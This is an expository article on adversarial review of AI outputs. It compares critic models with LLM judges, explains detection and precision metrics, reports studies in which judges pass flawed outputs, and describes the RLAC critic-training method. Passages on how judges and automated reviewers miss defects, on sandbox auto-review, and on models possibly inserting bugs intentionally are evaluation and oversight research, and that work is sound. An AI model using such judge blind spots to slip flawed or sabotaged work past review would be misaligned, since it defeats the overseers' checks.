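# Adversarial review alongside judge-based evaluation: a second model that looks for flaws

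## What judges and adversarial reviewers do

In adversarial review, a second model, called the critic, looks for faults in what an AI model has written. Developers usually run this review alongside an older method, in which a language model acts as a judge and scores the output, often against a list of criteria called a rubric. The critic has a narrower instruction than the judge. It looks only for what is wrong and returns a list of specific faults instead of a score.

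Both methods exist because people cannot read everything that models write. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains OpenAI's work on automated code review this way. Coding systems produce more code than humans can examine thoroughly, and they may introduce severe bugs, "whether accidentally or intentionally".

### A flawed function

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, show a critic at work on a small programming task. ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens a file, but only if the file lies inside the folder `/safedir`. Its answer compared the start of the file's path with the name of the folder. In outline, such a function looks like this:

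```python
def open_safe(path):
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full_path)
```

The function handles the obvious cases. It opens `/safedir/report.txt` and refuses `/etc/passwd`. It also refuses `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, because `abspath` resolves the `..` before the comparison. But it opens `/safedir_old/salaries.txt`, because that path also begins with `/safedir`, even though the file is in a different folder.

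This is a well-known mistake. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, the documentation for a rule in the code scanner CodeQL, describes the Java version and gives it a security severity of 9.3. Experienced programmers make it too. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46338* (2026) records it in a Python package for formatting documents, where a `startswith` check on the folder `docs` also allowed files from `docs_internal`. The maintainers had fixed the flaw before, but a later code change brought it back.

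Suppose a judge scores the function on a rubric with four criteria. It might return this:

| Criterion | Score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Returns a file object for a permitted path | 5 |
| Refuses files outside `/safedir` | 4 |
| Gives a clear error when it refuses | 5 |
| Is short and readable | 5 |

These scores are defensible, since the function does refuse nearly every outside file. But a programmer can't tell from the 4 what to fix, or whether there is anything to fix.

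A critic would return something more like this:

> **Line:** `if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):`
> **Problem:** the check compares characters, not folders.
> **Breaks on:** `/safedir_old/salaries.txt`, which the function opens.

The critic in the original example was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to point out errors. It flagged the use of `startswith()` and wrote that "Users could exploit this with symlinks or by naming directories similarly". (A symlink is a file that redirects to another location.) It recommended the Python function `os.path.commonpath`, or something more robust. A critic can identify a real flaw and still suggest an incomplete fix. `commonpath` compares whole folder names, so it stops `/safedir_old`, but it does not follow symlinks, so a programmer who only pasted it in would still leave the code open to the symlink exploit.

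### Judges, critics, findings and validators

A judge is a model or person that gives an output a score, a preference or a pass/fail verdict. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, classifies judges by what they are given and what they produce. A judge given one output at a time usually scores it, while a judge given two or more side by side picks the best or ranks them. When there are two, this is called pairwise preference.

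Either kind of judge can work from a rubric, and many rubrics are now checklists of yes/no questions. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), for example, models graded security reports on checklists, and a report passed only if the judge answered yes to every question.

A critic takes a task and an answer, the same input as a judge of single outputs, and returns findings. Each finding is a specific claim that something is wrong at a particular place in the output. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a product that reviews changes to software, gives an example for line 142 of `session.ts`, with severity "Important" and the comment "Token refresh races with logout, leaving stale sessions active". A reader can check this claim by looking at that line, but a score of 4 out of 5 can't be checked in a comparable way.

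A validator is anything outside the critic that determines whether a finding is true. For the file function, this simply means running the function on `/safedir_old/salaries.txt` and seeing whether the file opens. *RLAC* (2025), a method for training language models with a critic, uses two sorts of validator. When the model writes a short biography, the critic names one fact that is probably wrong and a program checks it against Wikipedia. When the model writes code, the critic proposes a test and the computer runs it. Many findings, such as the complaint that a paper's argument is weak, have no validator of this kind.

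### Counting the errors

One table of counts is enough to define the usual measures. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports on a judge that looked for violations in 1,000 model outputs, 83 of which really had one.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 47 | 36 | 83 |
| Sound outputs | 69 | 848 | 917 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

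The judge flags 47 of the 83 flawed outputs, a detection rate of 57%. It also mistakenly flags 69 of the 917 sound outputs, a false-alarm rate of 7.5%. Of its 116 flags, 47 are right, a precision of 41%. Most of its flags are wrong, even though it seldom flags a sound output, because there are eleven times as many sound outputs as flawed ones.

(Many papers call the detection rate recall or sensitivity. Papers that treat a sound output as the "positive" case call it the true negative rate, which is confusing but means the same thing.)

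The judge agrees with the human labels on the 47 violations it caught and the 848 sound outputs it passed, or about 90% of all outputs. A program that passed every output would have a higher agreement rate, 92%, but would detect no violations.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across 14 language models. The models judged feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs, and the researchers compared the verdicts with human labels. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid. Per 1,000 pieces of feedback, a judge with exactly those two rates would agree with the human labels about 907 times but accept 56 of the 75 invalid pieces. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback,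 which works out to about 82% agreement. Choosing a judge by agreement would therefore mean rejecting the one that catches twice as many bad outputs. These models are old by now, but agreement rates will mislead people wherever flaws are rare, whichever model is the judge.

When flaws are common, accuracy misleads by favoring judges that flag almost everything. Researchers often test judges on outputs with deliberately inserted errors, so most of the test set is flawed. One of the checklists that Asgari and colleagues tested caught 98.6% of the flawed reports and passed only 5.6% of the correct ones. It would score 89% accuracy on a test set that is 90% flawed, but 52% on a balanced set, about the same as random guessing.

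Cohen's kappa corrects a raw agreement rate for the agreement two raters would reach by chance, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of 21 judges, found that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot answers, amounts to a kappa of about 0.48. Collot and colleagues object that kappa still measures whether the judge is consistent with another rater, not whether it is right. They prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound outputs that the judge passes.

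Their argument concerns judges used to compare models. A judge with detection rate d and false-alarm rate f will report that a share dx + f(1 − x) of outputs are flawed when the true share is x. The difference it reports between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by d − f. For the judge in the table this factor is 0.49, so it reports only about half of any real difference. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as d − f, but it gives misses and false alarms equal weight, which may not suit a team that wants to keep dangerous outputs from its users.

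The human labels may also miss defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Two people independently read 80 of its conversations. For 90% of the conversations, they agreed on whether there was a defect (kappa 0.61). One reader flagged 15 defects and the other 9, with 8 in common. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one reader had caught and the other had missed. Studies that rely on human labels therefore probably undercount the real flaws.

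Critics are scored slightly differently from judges. A critic should get no credit for flagging a bad program over a bug that does not exist, so researchers measure both its precision, the share of its findings that are real, and its detection rate, the share of known errors it finds. McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert bugs into code, then had them rate whether each critique caught the inserted bug and whether it also contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also invented more, so a critic's detection rate means little without its precision. Instructions to the critic have a similar effect. According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk that shares its title with the OpenAI article, GPT-5 finds a lot but is much less precise when told to list every possible issue in a code change. When told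 to report only serious bugs, it becomes more precise but misses more.

### The steps of a review

An adversarial review begins with a search for flaws. One critic may read the whole output, or several may divide the work. In Anthropic's product, several agents read a proposed code change and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem.

Critics invent some of their findings, so the next step is to check them. A validator does this where one exists. Otherwise it can be done by a refuter, a model instructed to disprove each finding before anyone reports it. Zhang and colleagues used a refuting step in one round of their review of the ordering agent. The reviewers raised 147 suspected issues, of which the refuting step confirmed 85, explicitly rejected 22, and left 40 neither confirmed nor refuted. The quotation in a finding may also need checking. *Reinforcement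 Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about clips, uses a version of the RLAC method in which a separate model first checks that the claim under attack appears in the quoted passage. Without this check, the critic could win by attacking a claim that isn't in the answer.

The third step applies a rule to turn the surviving findings into a verdict. In *RLAC*, the critic proposes one flaw. If the validator confirms it, the answer earns 0 and the critic earns 1. Otherwise, the answer earns 1 and the critic earns 0. Anthropic's product skips this step by default, so its findings neither approve nor block a change. A team can add a rule by having its own software read the number of "Important" findings and block the change if there are any.

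Last, a person or program has to use the result, and a review can fail at this step even when the earlier ones went well. The ordering agent in Singapore had a built-in judge, which wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. The automatic gate meant to stop bad conversations failed none of them, because its developers had connected it only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests, and nothing used the judge's notes.

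### Where developers use it in 2026

Code review is the most visible use. In March 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets its Codex model review work done in Claude Code, Anthropic's rival coding tool. *codex-plugin-cc* (2026) has separate commands for an ordinary review and an "adversarial review", which questions design decisions and assumptions. Anthropic launched its own code review product the same month and runs it on nearly every code change in the company. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. The second figure may understate the rate of false findings, because engineers can ignore a bad comment without marking it. Neither figure measures the share of bugs caught, since nobody knows how many the reviewed code contained. A review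 takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average.

Critics also grade outputs during training, as in *RLAC*, and check mathematical proofs by identifying steps that do not follow. They review scientific papers too, because submissions have outgrown the supply of reviewers. *RubricReviewer* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this that borrows from both judging and adversarial review. The system writes a rubric for each paper, sends an agent to gather outside evidence, and bases its review on both.

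A second model can also check an agent's actions before the agent takes them. Coding agents normally work inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and need permission to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system in which a separate agent grants or denies that permission instead of the user. This separate agent is strictly speaking a judge, because it outputs a verdict, even if its instructions are adversarial.

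### Red-teaming and self-correction

People sometimes use "adversarial" for red-teaming, which is a different activity. A red-teamer gives a model inputs meant to make it misbehave, and the result is a prompt and the bad behaviour it produced. In an adversarial review, the critic attacks an output that already exists. With the file function, a red-teamer would try various requests to see which ones lead ChatGPT to write insecure code. A critic would take the one function and look for a file path that gets through. That path is also an input, but to the function rather than to ChatGPT.

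In self-correction, a model criticises its own answer and then rewrites it to improve it. McAleese and colleagues distinguish this from their critic, which is meant to help a person assess the answer. Earlier work on critiques by William Saunders and colleagues and proposals for debate between models share that aim. McAleese and colleagues add that self-correction has worked more clearly when the model gets new information along the way than when it only rereads what it wrote.

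Anthropic's reviewer has an option, `--fix`, that applies its findings to the code as soon as the review ends. This saves time, but the programmer then sees a false finding only after it has changed the program.

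## Why judges pass flawed outputs

A judge can pass a flawed output for three reasons. It may miss the flaw. It may detect the flaw but have no criterion to record it under. Or it may describe the flaw and give a high score anyway.

The judge that gave the file function 4 out of 5 for refusing files outside `/safedir` could have missed the problem with `/safedir_old`, or it could have found the problem and deducted one point for it. If the rubric had asked only about readability and error messages, the judge would have had no criterion under which to count the problem. A developer who sees only the scores can't tell these cases apart, but they need different repairs. If the judge missed the flaw, the solution is a better search, which is the purpose of a critic. In the other cases, adding a criterion or computing the score differently may be enough.

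### Flaws the judge does not notice

Jain and colleagues tested judges on feedback about student programs. Most of the judges accepted nearly all of the good feedback but rejected little of the bad, a tendency the researchers call "agreeableness bias."

Each judge received the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version and the test results, and had to list the student's mistakes before labelling each line of feedback "valid" or "invalid". Because there were only two labels, a missing criterion can't explain the judges' errors, though a judge could still have described a problem and then chosen "valid".

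Of the 453 lines of feedback that human experts labelled invalid, 91 should have been easy to spot because they referred to code that did not exist in the student's program. Yet 26% of the invalid lines were missed by all 14 judges, and only 2% were caught by all 14. No way of combining votes, including the minority veto that Jain and colleagues propose, can recover a flaw that every judge missed.

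The prompt may have made the judges more lenient, because its one worked example shows the verdict "valid". *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested the effect of such examples on a judge of answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than the human consensus did. An equal skew toward rejection barely changed its acceptance rate, though a stronger skew, which the experiment did not test, might have. Nobody has rerun the student-feedback test with a balanced prompt, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

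Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Claude caught far fewer errors in model-written answers than people did. Models have improved a lot since then, but judges still tend to err toward acceptance. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one for the strongest.

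These ratios depend partly on how many failures the test set contains, so the type of error is more informative. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task, which accounted for at least 48% of each judge's errors and about two-thirds of all errors. An unfinished task is easy to miss because everything on the screen may be correct. The judge has to compare the result with the request to notice what is missing. *OSReward* suggests telling judges to check explicitly for completion, but leaves testing this to future work.

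In one case, a judge's blind spot can be traced to its reading procedure. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei et al., 2026) proposes that scientists publish research as structured files that AI agents can use directly. The files list the claims, the experiments behind each claim, and the approaches that failed. An AI auditor reads the files, writes findings and gives scores. To test the auditor, the researchers inserted five errors into the files for each of 23 machine learning papers.

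| Inserted error | Sets in which the auditor found it (of 23) |
|---|---|
| A claim cites an experiment that does not exist | 23 |
| A claim recommends an approach that the files record as a dead end | 23 |
| A claim turns a narrow result into a universal one | 23 |
| A claim no longer states what would disprove it | 21 |
| An experiment says it tests a claim that does not exist | 5 |

The auditor checks the claims one at a time by looking up the experiments each one cites, so nothing leads it to an experiment that no claim cites. A more intelligent model might not do much better, but reading in a different order would help, as would a few lines of code.

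The project already has a format-checking program that tests for three of these five errors: both kinds of broken reference and the missing statement of what would disprove a claim. The auditor's overall detection rate of 83% therefore includes errors that can be found without a language model. The test also measured only whether the auditor found the inserted errors, not how many false findings it produced.

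### Flaws with no criterion to record them under

Zhang and colleagues studied an ordering agent that works in English and Mandarin. It searches the menu, fills a cart and answers questions about products. It should place an order only after the customer has clearly confirmed it. For the study, software generated conversations with five to nine customer messages each, covering 34 kinds of scenario, such as a large group order or a cancellation.

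The built-in judge marked each conversation pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalization, and could also note a suspected bug. A person read the full conversations and the agent's tool calls to find what the automatic checks missed.

In one batch, human review found nine recurring problems, of which the automatic checks had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 separate defects, but the gate that decides whether a conversation passes had passed all 100. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals for the detection rate are wide, at 6% to 55% in the first batch and 0% to 14% in the second. Judging by the numbering of the conversations, the first batch is part of the second, so the two results are not independent.

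The judge did, however, write bug notes on 125 of 220 conversations. Zhang and colleagues sorted these notes by keyword and looked up how the judge had scored the same conversations.

| Subject of the note | Notes | Scored under "brand voice" | Failed by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order confirmation and other guardrails | 105 | 104 | 0 |
| Contents of the cart | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
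| Product knowledge and tools | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 125 | 121 | 0 |

The judge scored 113 of the 114 notes about confirmation or the cart as "brand voice", because it had no criterion for either and brand voice was the vaguest one it had. The three criteria also didn't cover 15 of the 30 recurring problems that people identified over the whole project. Of those 15, eight concerned the state of the order, three concerned the guardrails, two concerned recovery from situations such as a cancelled request for help, and two concerned safety.

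In one conversation the customer asked what was in the cart, then wrote, "actually I just realised I'm allergic to dairy — go ahead and confirm anyway". A safe agent would check the cart for dairy before placing the order. The judge put this case under brand voice too, so a developer who trusted the scores would have worked on the agent's tone.

Better criteria alone would not have kept these conversations from passing, because the gate never used the scores. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not replied. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent replied and the judge wrote a note.

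Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge usually sees the defects but that the scoring and the gate discard its observations. The claim about the scoring and the gate is well supported, because it follows from how the developers connected the software, and a larger sample would not change it. The claim that the judge sees the defects is weaker, because the study did not check whether the judge's notes were true. The judge wrote notes on 125 of the 220 conversations (57%). But when two people independently read 80 conversations, at least one of them found a defect in only 16 (20%). If all 220 had defects at that rate, about 81 of the 125 notes would be on conversations in which neither reader would have found a defect. Human readers miss defects too, but they would have to miss about two-thirds of them for all the notes to be right.

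The obvious fix is to add criteria for order state, guardrails, recovery and safety, and to make the gate fail a conversation when the judge marks any of them down. This needs no critic and would probably cost little, but someone would first have to measure the judge's false-alarm rate on the new criteria. If the gate had failed every conversation with a note, it would have blocked more than half of all conversations, perhaps mostly for defects that weren't there.

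New criteria also don't help with defects the judge misses. According to Zhang and colleagues, the automatic checks did best on defects visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language, and worst on defects that span several messages. For example, one customer asked for the total for a flat white, asked two questions about caffeine, and then wrote "ok cool, just confirm my order". Judging the agent's response requires knowing which order was still open. These comparisons are rough, and they count only what reached the end of the pipeline, so they don't show whether the judge missed a defect or noted it but the note had no effect.

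For such cases, Zhang and colleagues suggest showing the judge the cart before and after each message, or letting it look up the cart with the agent's own tool. The lookup would act as a validator. They predict that new criteria alone would correct the labels but catch few more defects of this kind. They have not tested either change.

It is sometimes possible to correct a misleading failure rate without improving the judge. The earlier formula for the share of outputs that a judge reports as flawed, r = dx + f(1 − x), also works backwards. With d as the detection rate and f as the false-alarm rate, the true share is

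x = (r − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. If a gate fails 10% of conversations and catches only 20% of the bad ones, half of all conversations are bad if it never fails a good one, and a third are bad if it fails 5% of the good ones. But the ordering agent's gate ignored quality, so r, d and f were all zero for these defects. The formula then gives 0/0, so the gate's perfect record can't be used to estimate how many conversations were bad.

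Jain and colleagues fitted the same relation to the verdicts of their 14 judges. A single judge's estimate of how much of a model's feedback was valid could be off by up to 17.6 percentage points. With human labels for five of the models that wrote the feedback, the fitted estimate for a sixth was off by about 1.2 points. Such an estimate is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't show which outputs are bad.

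The ordering-agent study covers one agent, one brand and one judge, and a single analyst established the 23 defects. The generated conversations also included more hard, many-message scenarios than real customers would produce, which makes the automatic checks look worse. The study's percentages therefore probably won't carry over to other products. Other teams can still use the check it suggests, which is to take some known defects and see whether each one has a criterion, whether it lowers a score, and whether that score changes what happens next.

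### Scores that do not follow the findings

A judge can also have the right criterion, describe the flaw correctly and still give a good score. The auditor that Liu and colleagues built scores six aspects of a set of research files from 1 to 5, including the record of failed approaches. The rubric prescribes a 1 for that aspect when a claim contradicts the record, and a 2 when the record is merely boilerplate. In 22 of the 23 sets, the auditor found the inserted contradiction and labelled it "critical", but still gave that aspect a 3 or a 4.

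The auditor also inflated the overall grades. In 17 of the 23 sets, it rounded its average up just enough to pass the acceptance threshold, even though each set contained five inserted errors.

Liu and colleagues recommend that language models write findings and that ordinary code compute the scores and the verdict from them. For example, a critical finding could automatically cap the score for that aspect at 2. This rule would have worked in these 22 cases because the finding and its severity were right. But it would also allow one mistaken critical finding to cause sound research to be rejected. A developer who adopts this advice therefore needs to know the precision of the findings, which this experiment did not measure.

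*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in judges of school mathematics. The researchers collected 224 answers from high-school students' real exams, with experts' scores. For each answer, they gave four models the problem, a reference solution with points for each step, and the student's answer.

One student had to simplify a trigonometric function and then prove several things about it. The expression 2 sin x cos x equals sin 2x, but the student wrote 2 sin 2x and worked on the wrong function from then on. The expert gave 2 points out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro labeled the substitution a "Major Error" but gave 11. Its explanation was that "the logic and complexity of the solution remained valid despite the initial error". It also noted that the wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the right one.

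Many teachers give credit for correct work that follows from an early mistake. The expert here gave no such credit because the error was so basic. The judge and the expert agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about how much the mistake should lower the score.

In another example, Gemini noted that the student had checked only the first few terms of a sequence instead of proving the general case, and had added up a series incorrectly. It still gave 10 points, while the expert gave 5. In a third example, the student had left out the algebra that determines the sides of a triangle. Gemini mentioned the gap but treated the missing work as done and gave full marks. The expert gave 9 out of 14.

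These are chosen examples, so they don't show how often a judge identifies an error but deducts too few points for it. Overall, though, the judges' scores were often far off. Qwen 3.5 Plus, the best of the four, differed from the expert by two points or more on 26% of the answers, and DeepSeek-V3.2, the worst, on 49%. An unclear rubric is unlikely to explain this, because when a second person graded 50 of the answers with the same rubric, the two human scores never differed by two points or more.

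Mao and colleagues classified the 64 answers on which Gemini's score was off by at least two points. Of these, 26 concerned how heavily to penalize an error, 20 involved gaps in the logic, and 18 involved missing steps or unusual presentation. Telling Gemini to verify the work before scoring did not help, and the share of answers with a large scoring error rose from 29% to 35%. This makes sense if many of the misjudgments were about penalties, because rechecking the algebra doesn't tell a judge how many points to deduct. Giving the judges two graded answers to the same problem did not fix the scores either.

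The same judges did better on solutions written by language models posing as students. Gemini's share of large errors fell from 29% to 13%. So a developer who tests a judge only on machine-written mistakes may overestimate how well it will grade people's work.

One possible reason that scores don't reflect the findings is that the judge writes the score first. A language model generates text in order, so nothing it notices while writing the explanation can change a score it has already given, and the explanation tends to defend that score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of judges that guide self-improving agents, describes this problem and recommends asking for the reasoning first. That seems sensible, but the mathematics judges did reason before scoring and still gave too many points.

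Judges may also base their scores on something other than their own critique. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that judges of code give too much credit for good names, clean structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to defects that appear only when the program runs. In one case the judge gave 4 out of 5 and a human gave 2. Agreement between judges does not rule this out. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three leading models judge the work of 32 others in 105,600 evaluations. The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual outputs correlated at only 0.72. Sharing just the structure of a rubric accounted for 62% of the total agreement.

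Song and colleagues argue that judges write sophisticated critiques but then score on surface features that all judges respond to. Their agreement figures are consistent with this, but the auditor's 22 "critical" findings are more direct evidence, because each finding contradicts the score that appears beside it.

### Judges that are too strict

Leniency is common but not universal, and it can depend on the prompt as much as on the model. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared recent models under prompts of different lengths. The counts below are calculated from the number of errors it reports for each judge and the share of those errors that were lenient. Each row covers about 1,200 verdicts.

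| Judge | Prompt | Too lenient | Too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Base | 74 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Long | 61 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Base | 31 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Long | 18 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Base | 32 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Long | 18 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Base | 19 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Long | 22 | 54 |

The long prompt barely changed GPT-5.5's accuracy, which stayed at about 97%, but its errors went from mostly wrong acceptances to an even split between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. DeepSeek V4 Pro became much stricter, wrongly rejecting 50 more outputs, yet it also wrongly accepted slightly more than before. Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed lenient. A developer who changes the prompt or the model therefore has to measure both kinds of error again.

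*OSReward* found a similar split among judges of computer tasks. One large group accepted almost everything, including failures. A smaller group, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, caught more failures but also rejected more successes.

Judges may be harsher than people when rating quality on a scale. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three inexpensive language models against human ratings of learner essays, chatbot dialogues and other texts. On six of the seven sets of ratings with ordered levels, all three models gave lower scores on average than the human raters did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest the raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. They also cite earlier work in which language models graded essays more harshly than people did and penalized small errors that people tended to overlook.

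A judge can give lower scores on average without finding more flaws. If it takes a point off every essay, it looks strict but is no better at telling which essays are bad. On the learner essays, the judges in this study (the three language models and a cheaper classifier) agreed more with one another (average weighted kappa of 0.38) than with the human ratings (0.18).

Just telling a model to be strict can make it score outputs too low. *Beyond Consensus: Downward Bias and Role Asymmetry in Multi-Agent LLM Judges* (2026) tested groups of judges in which one had a strict role and another a lenient one. The strict role alone pushed scores well below human scores, and a single judge with no assigned role matched human scores better than any of the groups did. Strict judges can also fail an output over something trivial. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge failed an agent for not mentioning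 a stray fragment of punctuation.

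## Checking a list of criteria versus searching for the worst flaw

A stricter judge deducts more points for a flaw, but its score is still a total over the criteria in its rubric. A critic instead looks for the requirement that the output is most likely to fail, whether or not anyone has written it down.

### The average and the minimum

A judge that checks a rubric of m criteria gives each one a verdict v, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The simplest score is the average, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use in *Rubric Armor*:

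score = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ) / m

Other rubrics weight the criteria. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives a critical criterion a weight of 5, a major one 3 and a minor one 1. The score is the total weight of the criteria that the output passes, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

An adversarial review aims for the minimum instead. If C is the set of all requirements that the output should meet, listed or not, then

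result = the smallest v(c) for any c in C

This is 1 if the output meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The table applies these rules to a rubric with 20 equally weighted criteria.

| Output | Average over the list | Minimum over the list | Minimum over all requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Fails 1 of the 20 criteria | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails 10 of the 20 criteria | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
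| Meets all 20, but has a fatal flaw that is not on the list | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

An output that fails one listed criterion loses either 0.05 or its entire score, depending on the scoring rule. Changing the rule doesn't affect the output with the unlisted flaw, because only a search beyond the list can lower its score.

In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of France, and the answer correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The judge for the ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied had the same problem, because it had no criterion for the contents of the cart.

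Developers can also adopt a stricter rule without a critic. As *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains, decision theorists call a rule compensatory if strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another, and non-compensatory if one bad result limits the overall score. Some rubrics mix the two. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) marks certain criteria as essential. The score is zero if the output fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and otherwise it is a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria that must all hold, so that meeting easy criteria can't make up for failing a critical one.

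Such rules still depend on what the judge notices. The judge gave the file function 4 out of 5 for refusing outside files, even though it opens `/safedir_old/salaries.txt`. Even if that criterion had been essential, the function would have kept its score, because 4 out of 5 counts as partly meeting a single essential criterion.

A real critic also only approximates the minimum, by guessing where the output fails. Suppose it finds a real failure in a flawed output with probability d, and the validator makes no mistakes. A flawed output then scores 0 with probability d and 1 otherwise, while a sound output always scores 1. The score can therefore be too high but never too low, and the better the critic searches, the more often the score matches the true minimum.

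### How RLAC trains a model against a critic

*RLAC*, which first appeared in November 2025, uses this idea to train language models through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the better ones more likely. The model being trained is called the generator.

The derivation starts from the goal that an output should meet every requirement. Each verdict is 0 or 1, so multiplying all the verdicts gives 1 only if every one is 1. The product is therefore the same as the minimum. But nobody can compute this minimum for most tasks, because the requirements may be unlimited. A program, for example, should work on every possible input. *RLAC* replaces the minimum over requirements with a second model that tries to find a failing one:

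max over generators, min over critics, of the average of R(s, a, c)

Here, s is the task, a is the generator's answer, c is the requirement that the critic picks, and R is the validator's verdict. The generator tries to make R high and the critic tries to make it low. This problem has the same solution as the original goal only if the critic always finds a failing requirement when one exists, which no actual critic does.

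Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The generator writes several answers to the same task (ten biographies or eight programs).
2. The critic reads each answer and names likely failures, which are four claims per biography or two test inputs per program.
3. The validator checks each proposed failure.
4. Training makes the generator more likely to write answers like those that survived, and the critic more likely to write findings like those that the validator confirmed.

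For biographies, the critic must give the sentence number and state the false claim in at most eight words. The validator checks that the sentence makes this claim before looking the claim up in Wikipedia.

For code, the critic supplies only an input. The validator runs it on the generator's program and on a reference program, and counts a failure if the outputs differ. The critic therefore has to identify only where a program might go wrong, without working out the correct output. The weak point is the reference program, which a language model also wrote. The researchers kept only references that passed the dataset's own tests, but a reference can still give the wrong output for inputs those tests don't cover.

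One published example shows what the critic learns. The generator had to write a function that manages a drawing canvas, a grid of filled and empty pixels. When the user enlarges the canvas, the new area should be empty. The generator's function returned a blank canvas of the new size, which erased the drawing. Before training, the critic proposed enlarging a canvas with no pixels, a test that the faulty function passes. After training, it proposed enlarging a filled 2 × 2 canvas to 3 × 3, which exposes the bug.

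### Results on biographies and code

The main biography experiment in *RLAC* trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write eight-sentence biographies. It compared the critic with two alternatives. One checks every fact in every biography, and the other uses a reward model, a judge trained on human preferences to give each answer a single score. Factual precision is the share of stated facts that are correct.

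| Training method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Factual precision | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Critic and validator | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic needed less than a fifth of the checks because it picks four of the about 30 facts in an eight-sentence biography. Checking every fact can also distort the reward, because overlapping facts count separately. A sentence that calls Aaron Kwok a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor may yield six overlapping facts, such as "is a singer" and "is a Hong Kong singer".

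Using the critic requires far fewer checks than checking every fact, but precision is only slightly higher. The critic's biographies contained fewer false facts but also slightly fewer true ones. In three repeated runs with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, average precision was 0.831 with the critic and 0.793 with exhaustive checking, each with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so the advantage in precision is probably real. The difference in correct facts in those runs, 21.5 with the critic against 21.7, is well within the variation between runs. On medical topics, precision was again slightly higher with the critic, at 0.955 against 0.945.

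The comparison with the reward model is less fair. The fact-checking program that served as the validator also produced the final scores, so the critic and the exhaustive method, unlike the reward model, were trained on the same measure used to evaluate them.

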